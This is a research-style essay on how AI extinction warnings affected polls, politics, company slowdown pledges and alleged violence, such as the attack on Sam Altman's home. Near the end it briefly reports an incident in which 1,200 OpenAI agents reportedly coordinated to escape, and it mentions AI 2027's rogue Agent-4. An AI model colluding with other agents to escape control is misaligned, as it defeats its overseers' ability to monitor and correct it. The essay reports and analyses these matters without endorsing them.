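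In September 2026, warnings by Anthropic staff spread around the world. Their effect on opinion is hard to measure because most of the polls that followed had no matching poll just before. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared the week of the warnings. Both report that worry has risen since the previous survey, but the rise may have begun long before September. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives may date from just before or just after the warnings.

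The closest match is Gallup's monthly question. Its wording stayed the same, and the result was 1% in August, September and October. The October poll was the first conducted entirely after the warnings. Rounding could hide a rise of half a point, but not a surge to 20% like the one in *AI 2027*.

Quinnipiac also repeated a question about AI's effect on daily life. In late September, 53% of Americans expected more harm than good, little changed from March. This is only an indirect test of the warnings' effect, because a warning about extinction might not change what people expect from AI day to day. Although 73% were concerned about human survival, people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

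SmarterArticles concludes that "nothing happened" after the warnings, and calls the size of PauseAI's London protest the most exact measure of the gap between belief and behaviour. But the protest took place in February, so it can't measure the response to events in September. The essay also calls it odd that people who fear AI keep using it, but the two are consistent, since one person giving up a chatbot would do nothing to prevent extinction. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found the same combination in Britain, where half the public uses AI every week.

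### The gap between parties

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, that share had risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives. Republicans are also less concerned about the risks of AI in general. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called those risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

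This division seems fairly new. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on decision-making, measured 16 worries about AI in October 2025, according to Travis M.'s technical write-up, and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Two months later, Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology made no difference to support for regulation, although their analysis pooled seven countries and could have missed a gap in one. Differences in the questions asked may explain part of the disagreement between surveys, so the political divide may not have opened entirely in 2026.

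The gap between Democrats and Republicans is narrower on policy than on worry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. On AI, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

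The gap between liberals and conservatives on the extinction question opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' views hardly changed. This differs from the polarisation campaigners usually fear, in which warnings turn one side against them. Donald Trump's support for the AI industry may have made his opponents more worried, while his dismissal of extinction fears gave his supporters a reason not to follow. The warnings may instead have persuaded people on both sides, with loyalty to Trump cancelling the effect among conservatives, and the polls fit either explanation.

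### Why a trend can't show what warnings did

No comparable country had the same chatbots, layoffs and data centres but no warnings, so the polls alone can't separate their effects.

Extinction worry rose 6 points between March and June 2025, and *AI 2027* came out in April, but this is weak evidence that the scenario caused the rise. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference is about 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, only slightly less than the rise. The scenario's early readers were also too few to account for the rise unless many other people heard about it secondhand.

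Other worries rose too. Over the same three months, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes went from 58% to 63%, about dependence on technology from 45% to 50%, and about reduced creativity from 44% to 49%. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society had already risen from 34% to 40% between December and March, before *AI 2027* came out. People were apparently turning against AI in general. Job fears don't explain this shift well either, because the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry had dropped from 48% in August 2024 to 31%.

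By 2026 jobs were a more plausible cause of concern, at least among the young. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported in August, before the Anthropic warnings, that young adults were growing more concerned and expected AI to take jobs. Pew then surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that more people worried AI was moving too fast, which the warnings could easily have encouraged. But negative views of AI's effect on the environment and on schools also rose sharply, led by young adults. Data centres and students' use of chatbots are obvious reasons for these views, and stories about superintelligence are unlikely to make people worry about schools.

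Using AI may make people take the danger more seriously. In YouGov's survey of nine threats, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users probably also read more about AI, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of reading warnings about it.

Pollsters on a panel for The Argument, an American magazine, expected a crisis to do more than anything else to raise the salience of AI. They compared AI with abortion, where polls had not shown how much ending Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If they are right, salience could stay near 1% for years and then rise within weeks. A warning published beforehand might then influence what people demand, even if it had not changed any poll results.

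Pollsters could learn more from the next prominent warning at little cost. A company that interviews people every day could ask identical questions throughout and compare the people it happened to reach in the two days before the warning with those it reached in the two days after. Layoffs and data centres would hardly change in that time, so they would be unlikely to explain a difference in the answers. Interviewing the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

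## What followed the publication of AI 2027 and other prominent warnings

Polls can miss a warning's effect on the few people who make policy. Researchers can detect such an effect by tracing a single warning from its readers to a government decision, provided they also fairly consider other explanations for the decision.

### AI 2027 and the vice president

Eli Lifland told AXRP that the response to *AI 2027* was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. In the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, 166,000 people watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo also appeared on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show and the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. One YouTube host went through the scenario page by page. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers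 working on problems such as AI risk, made a film of the scenario that drew several million views. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours counts Vice President JD Vance among the scenario's millions of readers.

In mid-May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Six days later the *Times* published an interview that Douthat had recorded with JD Vance in Rome (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper and was worried. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

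People who follow AI policy disagreed about Vice President Vance's answer on a pause. Some thought it showed that *AI 2027* had failed, because Vance treated a pause mainly as a way to lose to China, and policymakers who see the choice that way will never pause. Others thought the answer was a remarkable success for one piece of writing, because Vance hadn't dismissed a pause even though Washington had seen new technologies as a contest with China for a decade. In their view, he had raised a reasonable question about whether China would keep to it.

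The second reading seems fairer to Vance, but it overstates the scenario's influence. He had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech that February, and his tone had changed by May. But in May he was answering a columnist who had brought up the danger, and the different setting may explain the change.

Vance had also found a gap in *AI 2027*, which didn't explain how the United States could pause AI development for a year without losing to China. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending with a pause of more than two or three months, but couldn't make it realistic because it needed too much cooperation between countries. The team published its answer, a verified deal between the two countries, in July 2026.

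American policy didn't become more cautious after the interview. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills in the spring of 2026. Vance's remarks show that the scenario reached the top of the government, but no federal measure in the year after its publication can be traced to it.

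### How the year in the title affected credibility

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) was 2027 when the team began drafting in early 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story's dates by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so the team mostly left them alone. All the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, though Lifland's median was never that early. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's medians.

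| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When Kokotajlo gave his new date in November 2025, critics treated it as a retraction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that the industry exaggerates what AI can do, announced that the "AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed." He wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt misled. Krishnan had come from a venture capital firm that opposes most AI regulation, so he may never have been a sympathetic reader. Still, *AI 2027* had a year in its title, which gave him a reason to distrust its authors that a vaguer title would not have.

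Marcus went further and claimed that the United States had built its whole AI policy around the idea that AGI was close. This is hard to reconcile with the administration's opposition to safety bills in Nebraska. It would have had little reason to fight them if it had expected the events of *AI 2027* within two years.

Several newspapers then made the revision look bigger than it was by comparing the earlier most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the mistaken comparison gives about three and a half. Some newspapers also attributed dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo when they came from Lifland's settings. The project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default, which is sensible because few journalists will check whose settings produced a graph.

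The forecasts then moved back towards the original dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judged that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75%, an event that the scenario places twelve months away would take sixteen months. That is a good record for a scenario that critics had called fiction, although the authors were assessing their own work.

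AI 2027's worst error was to greatly overestimate how many people would name AI as a top problem in polls by mid-2026. Its team now wonders whether they chose the wrong survey to measure this.

The title therefore had a mixed effect on credibility. Lifland thinks it led many people to accept that AGI could come soon, which was one of its aims, but also drew more attention to a single year than he had expected. Anyone who took 2027 as a promise will feel cheated if the year passes without AGI, and the authors' explanation about modes and medians, though true, will sound like an excuse.

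### What the critics changed

Published criticism changed the forecast. Peter Johnson, who first commented on Reddit, noticed that one version of the timelines model assumed such explosive growth that it produced AGI within a few years from almost any starting point. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented this part quickly and crudely. A blogger called titotal later published a much longer critique. Lifland told AXRP that the team adjusted the model because of it, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down.

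A Reddit user found the flaw after more than 100 people had commented on drafts, which supports the argument that authors can't predict who will find a mistake.

Other objections remain unsettled, including one from the software entrepreneur Steve Newman. AI 2027 estimates that the last stretch to superintelligence would take about a hundred years of ordinary research, which AI would compress into roughly one. Newman argued that this requires nearly every part of the research to speed up. If 5% of the work can't be accelerated, that part alone takes five years. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that by this stage of the scenario the AIs are better than people at every task, so no human step would slow the research. He accepted that a shortage of computing power still could.

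The authors had also hoped that others would write competing scenarios. One blogger, Yitzi, soon wrote a version in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the 2030s. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, offered 8-to-1 odds that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo had written in 2021. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives followed, given how much attention the original got. People argued a lot about one scenario but had few others to compare it with, which probably made it easier for readers to mistake it for a prediction.

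### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter has a more direct link to legislation than *AI 2027* does. In April 2023, a few weeks after the letter appeared, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its main message. They promised rules for very powerful AI and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, to convene a world summit.

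The finished Act includes duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The letter may have strengthened those duties or brought them forward, but it didn't introduce the subject. EU governments had already added general-purpose AI to their version of the text in December 2022, before the letter.

In May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alongside Marcus, who had signed the letter. When the proposed moratorium came up, Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. This resembled what the letter had requested, but he didn't attribute it to the letter, and OpenAI carried on with its other work. Elon Musk, another signatory, had founded his own AI company that March.

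European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement word for word in her annual address in September 2023. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak did the same in a speech a week before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

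Sunak had announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement came out, but he had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May, and their joint account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. His government had also promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April. The meeting may have persuaded him, with the statement mainly giving him something to quote. All three company heads also signed the statement, so the two influences are nearly impossible to separate.

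The White House had reasons for concern besides the letters. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Biden signed his executive order a few months later, when ChatGPT had already made AI hard for any president to ignore. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of private forums on AI that autumn, one of them partly about doomsday scenarios. The forums led to no federal law on catastrophic risk.

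### September 2026: a resignation and a proposed truce

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. By 10 September Coxon's post had 142 million views, according to *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

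Members of Congress from both parties responded with alarm, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). The Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. Even Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". President Trump said he had no such concerns.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill, which ten years of hearings had failed to do. But much of what politicians promoted that week was older than the post. Representative Ted Lieu was renewing his push for a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence. The post seems to have drawn attention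 to existing proposals more than it led to new ones.

Congressional leaders showed less urgency. Solender reported that the House had four working days left before the November election, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a bill about data centres, which would not address the danger Coxon described. Despite Cruz's alarm, his Senate committee, which is responsible for technology, had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months, according to a critic quoted by Common Dreams. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won control of Congress.

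Some of the interest led to meetings. Sanders arranged a private hour-long meeting for senators with Geoffrey Hinton and two other experts, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. Coxon's post may have helped him get the invitation, though it could also have been in preparation for months.

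One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject. This suggests that a warning can help a proposal even when the proposal's supporters don't believe the warning.

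The companies acted faster than Congress. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He offered to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked the government to make it legal for competitors to coordinate. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in principle the same day.

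Coxon's resignation can't be the whole reason for this. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a June report in which Anthropic had already called for leading labs to slow down or pause. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP. The companies also had commercial and political worries. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the labs feared both parties would rush to stop AI before the election. A slowdown the companies designed themselves would be much easier for them to accept.

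### Hostile responses and the claim of a cartel

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which gives customers less for their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies decide how safe it is.

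The lawyers in the Sherman Act suit over the AI slowdown pact built their complaint from what the companies had published. Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Public warnings therefore carry a legal risk that private ones mostly avoid. If the suit succeeds, companies may say less in public about slowing down, which would make it harder for outsiders to hold them to it.

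In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since the companies requesting the exemption would benefit from weaker competition. But a collective slowdown will look like a cartel whatever its motive, because both involve competitors agreeing to hold back. The best way to tell them apart is to see whether the companies accept limits that outsiders set and check.

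Other critics rejected the warning itself. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) made much the same complaint about advertising as Serazio. Marcus disputed the warning in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but he also defended Coxon against false claims about his career and a baseless story that he was a Democratic operative. The personal attacks apparently came mostly from the right and the charge of salesmanship partly from the left, so hostility to the warning didn't follow party lines.

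In *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, Nathan Gardels (2026), who edits the magazine *Noema*, took the danger seriously and welcomed a pause. He doubted whether any safeguards could be good enough, and recalled former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's advice to unplug AI agents once people can't understand how they communicate. If Gardels is right that conceding danger raises public anxiety, Amodei's essay would have frightened people more than it reassured them, because someone at the top of the company was confirming Coxon's account.

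Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, made the more practical complaint that Coxon didn't tell people what to do. Research on fear appeals suggests that this matters. A member of Congress who read the post could sponsor a bill, but most other readers had no obvious next step.

### What the companies proposed by December

Companies carried out Amodei's offer of outside evaluators more clearly than any other promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups, keeping the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike the fictional British testers in *AI 2027*,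 these evaluators may be able to see a dangerous system before its release.

In October 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates criticized it as weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws. At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with higher limits only for companies that could show adequate safeguards.

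All of these measures depend on the companies' continued consent, so they could end quickly. Their timing suggests that the September warnings sped them up, but the companies might have agreed to them without the warnings, especially as Anthropic had been calling for a slowdown since June.

### Did stories or new capabilities move governments?

These cases can show that an official used a warning, and they can rule out a supposed cause that came after the event. But they offer no comparison, and they cover only famous warnings, leaving out the many that nobody in power noticed.

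The main rival explanation for government action in 2026 is that governments reacted to what AI systems could do. Platformer attributed the change in the White House to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials that spring. Platformer's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) likewise described an administration that had spent a year dismantling Biden's safety measures until rapid advances forced it to reconsider.

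The dates fit this explanation well. *AI 2027* had been public for a year, and the vice president had read it, without any visible effect on federal safety policy. Within about a month of Mythos's announcement, the administration was discussing government review of new models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to provide early access to theirs. Officials' concerns about hacking and their wish to see models before release also make sense as a response to Mythos, whereas pre-release review would not have caught Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

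Association with the warnings may even have done some harm. When Trump postponed his executive order in May, a source told Axios that it was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*). The same source gave Trump's dislike of regulation as the main reason, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had both spoken to him just beforehand. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the delay and the softer final text as signs of technology executives' influence. The "doomer" label was probably more a convenient insult for opponents than a cause of the outcome.

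The reaction in September is harder to explain by capabilities alone, since no new model came out that week and lawmakers were plainly responding to Coxon and Hubinger. But Amodei had been saying similar things for years, and Hinton had left Google to say them in 2023, and neither set off a comparable rush in Congress. Coxon spoke a few weeks after news of the Hugging Face incident, in which, by Gardels's account, 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to escape. That news would have made his warning much easier to believe, though his resignation and Hubinger's agreement also made it more dramatic than another interview with a chief executive.

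Both explanations can be true, because someone who has read a story about AI systems escaping control may recognise the first signs sooner. Vance is the obvious person to ask, and if he or his staff said that *AI 2027* had shaped how they understood Mythos, that would be better evidence of the scenario's influence than any view count.

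## Violence, distress and other harms attributed to AI warnings

The most serious charge against people who publish warnings about extinction is that they will lead someone to decide that killing is justified. Critics pressed this charge after a 20-year-old Texan allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. Other alleged harms, such as anxiety and wasted political effort, are less serious but could affect many more people.

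### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The main official account, an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama threw the firebomb at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to the top of a driveway gate, and arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m. There he hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

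He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". He listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter for Altman to read if he survived. If the document is genuine, he made the connection with extinction himself, before commentators did.

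The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay called "A Eulogy for Man" from a blog in the attacker's name. The essay argues that advanced civilisations tend to conquer less advanced ones, and that humanity is building a superior intelligence anyway "because a few insecure men at the top decided so". It also praises the Warrior, who is "not only willing to die for his Ideas, but willing to kill too". Three days after the attack, the FBI said it still had work to do on the blog.

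Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public forum on Discord about two years earlier. In December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to The Decoder, a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) describes one of his 34 messages as ambiguous and says none of them explicitly called for violence. It adds that he never had a role in the group or came to an event.

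He also posted on the forum of Stop AI, a separate group whose founders favoured civil disobedience. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a statement in which the group said he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, received a firm yes and stopped posting. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that he had talked with the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare. Both forums enforced their rules, but this only kept talk of violence off the forums themselves.

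The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home faces two federal charges and eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

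The two sides disagree about his mental state. In April Jenkins said there was no evidence of mental illness. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that by July the court had heard he has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, but the defence wasn't seeking diversion at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police had been looking for a young woman who phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, so it isn't certain that he acted alone.

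### The dispute over blame

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who reportedly felt misled by *AI 2027*, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quoted his post alongside replies that AI executives had also predicted disaster. In another post, Krishnan called the attack the "logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

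Killing one company's chief executive doesn't follow logically from the book's argument that everyone dies if *anyone* builds superhuman AI, because his competitors would carry on. But a disturbed reader might not reason that far. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, makes the more plausible claim, which she put to Goldman, that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) similarly recommends toning down the language while continuing to discuss the risks.

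PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack. PauseAI also argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. That may well be true of some people, but finding PauseAI two years earlier evidently did not restrain the accused. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts, so the community has to work actively to prevent radicalisation.

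When Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that he and his fellow executives had spent a decade escalating it. In 2014 Elon Musk talked of "summoning the demon". In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that humanity needed to wake up. This is a good reply to anyone who blames only campaigners, but it doesn't show that the rhetoric is harmless, because executives and campaigners could equally share the responsibility.

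Platformer also argued that people who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, and that OpenAI had repeatedly lobbied against such laws. In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026), the journalist Robert Wright made a related point about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation. Wright held neither Brockman nor Yudkowsky morally responsible. But in guessing at causes, he saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than the perception that powerful people were blocking them. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reported a similar concern that describing AI as inevitable can make people desperate.

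"A Eulogy for Man" fits both explanations, since its author fears extinction and resents the few men he thinks chose it for everyone. If both mattered, milder warnings would address only the fear.

### What one attack can show

The document and the blog, if authentic, show that the prospect of human extinction from AI gave the accused a justification and a list of targets. They can't show that he would have been peaceful if he had never heard of AI risk, because someone in a mental health crisis might have become violent for another cause.

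A diagnosis wouldn't settle the matter either. In *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with members of terrorist groups and found a history of mental illness in about 32% of the lone actors and about 3% of the group members. Illness and ideology can combine, so the defence's claim about psychosis and Weiss-Blatt's claim about rhetoric could both be right.

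One case is weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen. If they are independent and rare, a count of one is statistically compatible with an underlying average of about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same period, so the attack could be a freak event or the first of several. Going by polls, more than 100 million American adults are concerned about AI ending humanity, so even at the top of that range, almost none of them would become violent. Publishers still can't dismiss the risk, because a single successful attack could kill someone.

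Experiments on violent language partly support the idea that a few people respond very differently from the rest. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a policy, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities but not in the sample as a whole. Kalmoe measured attitudes rather than acts, and AI scenarios describe violence by machines more than they urge people to fight. Still, his result suggests that publishers should avoid describing named executives as enemies to be defeated, and they lose little by doing so because the warning doesn't depend on such language.

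Violence can also affect the movement that its perpetrator claims to support. In experiments published in 2022 by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, radical tactics by one group made people more supportive of a moderate group with the same cause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can have the opposite effect, because it makes the whole movement feel tarnished. Leicht's condition, that the public can tell radicals from moderates, may not hold here, because the groups PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse.

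An earlier incident involved someone much closer to the movement, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go there and "murder people". Security staff reported no sign of an active threat, according to Techdirt, but *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* says the company told employees to remove their badges when leaving and not to wear its logo. No attack followed. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing the following April.

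PauseAI US had already expelled Kirchner and his co-founder because they wanted to protest peacefully but illegally. This protected PauseAI's reputation, but it also left them to start a group with looser rules. Campaigners can therefore reasonably say that they didn't know the Altman suspect, but they can't say the same of everyone accused of threatening violence.

### Anxiety and hopelessness

There is very little good clinical evidence on whether AI warnings make people ill, and most research on fear of AI does not measure illness. A clinical study would use a diagnostic interview or a validated screening tool such as the GAD-7, a questionnaire about how often seven symptoms of anxiety have bothered someone in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 21, and doctors usually treat 10 or more as a reason to investigate further.

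*Existential Anxiety About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Jawaher Alkhalifah and colleagues, appeared in a psychiatry journal but was based on a questionnaire, not diagnoses. Of its 300 participants, 96% reported fear of death in connection with AI, 93% reported guilt about possible AI catastrophes and 79% reported a sense of emptiness. These figures are too high to be believable as a measure of distress. In American polls the following year, fewer than half of adults were even somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and concern is much milder than dread. The participants may have been unusual, or the questions may have been very easy to agree with.

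Many other studies measure "AI anxiety". A widely used scale by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang has 21 items in four groups: learning to use AI, losing one's job to it, its misuse or loss of control, and the creepiness of humanlike robots. Someone can score high because new software makes them nervous, so a rise in the total score would not be evidence about the effect of extinction warnings unless researchers reported the items on loss of control separately.

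Climate researchers have asked more useful questions about distress. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The second figure is closer to the harm that concerns critics of alarm, although it relies on people's own judgement of what was affecting them. A similar survey about AI would help to distinguish people who say they are worried when asked from those whose worry disrupts their daily lives.

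The anecdotes are hard to interpret. In 2025 Alice Blair told *Forbes* that she had left MIT because she feared advanced AI might kill her before she graduated. Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* that he wasn't saving for retirement. Neither account describes an illness. Blair acted on her fear by going to work for the Center for AI Safety, and whether leaving was a mistake depends mostly on whether she was right about AI. If she was wrong, she gave up a degree for nothing, a loss that would not show up in a measure of anxiety.

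A small study could miss even a serious effect. Suppose reading a scenario raises the share of people scoring 10 or more on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, from 10% to 12%. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, yet among a million readers it would mean 20,000 more people with troubling symptoms. The lack of clinical evidence is therefore a reason to run a larger trial. Until then, it doesn't justify claiming that scenarios are safe for everyone or that they are damaging a generation.

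### Data centres as the wrong target

Fear of AI could also direct political effort at the wrong targets. Someone afraid of superintelligence may join a campaign against a nearby data centre, which houses computers that train and run AI systems, even if blocking the centre would do little to reduce the danger.

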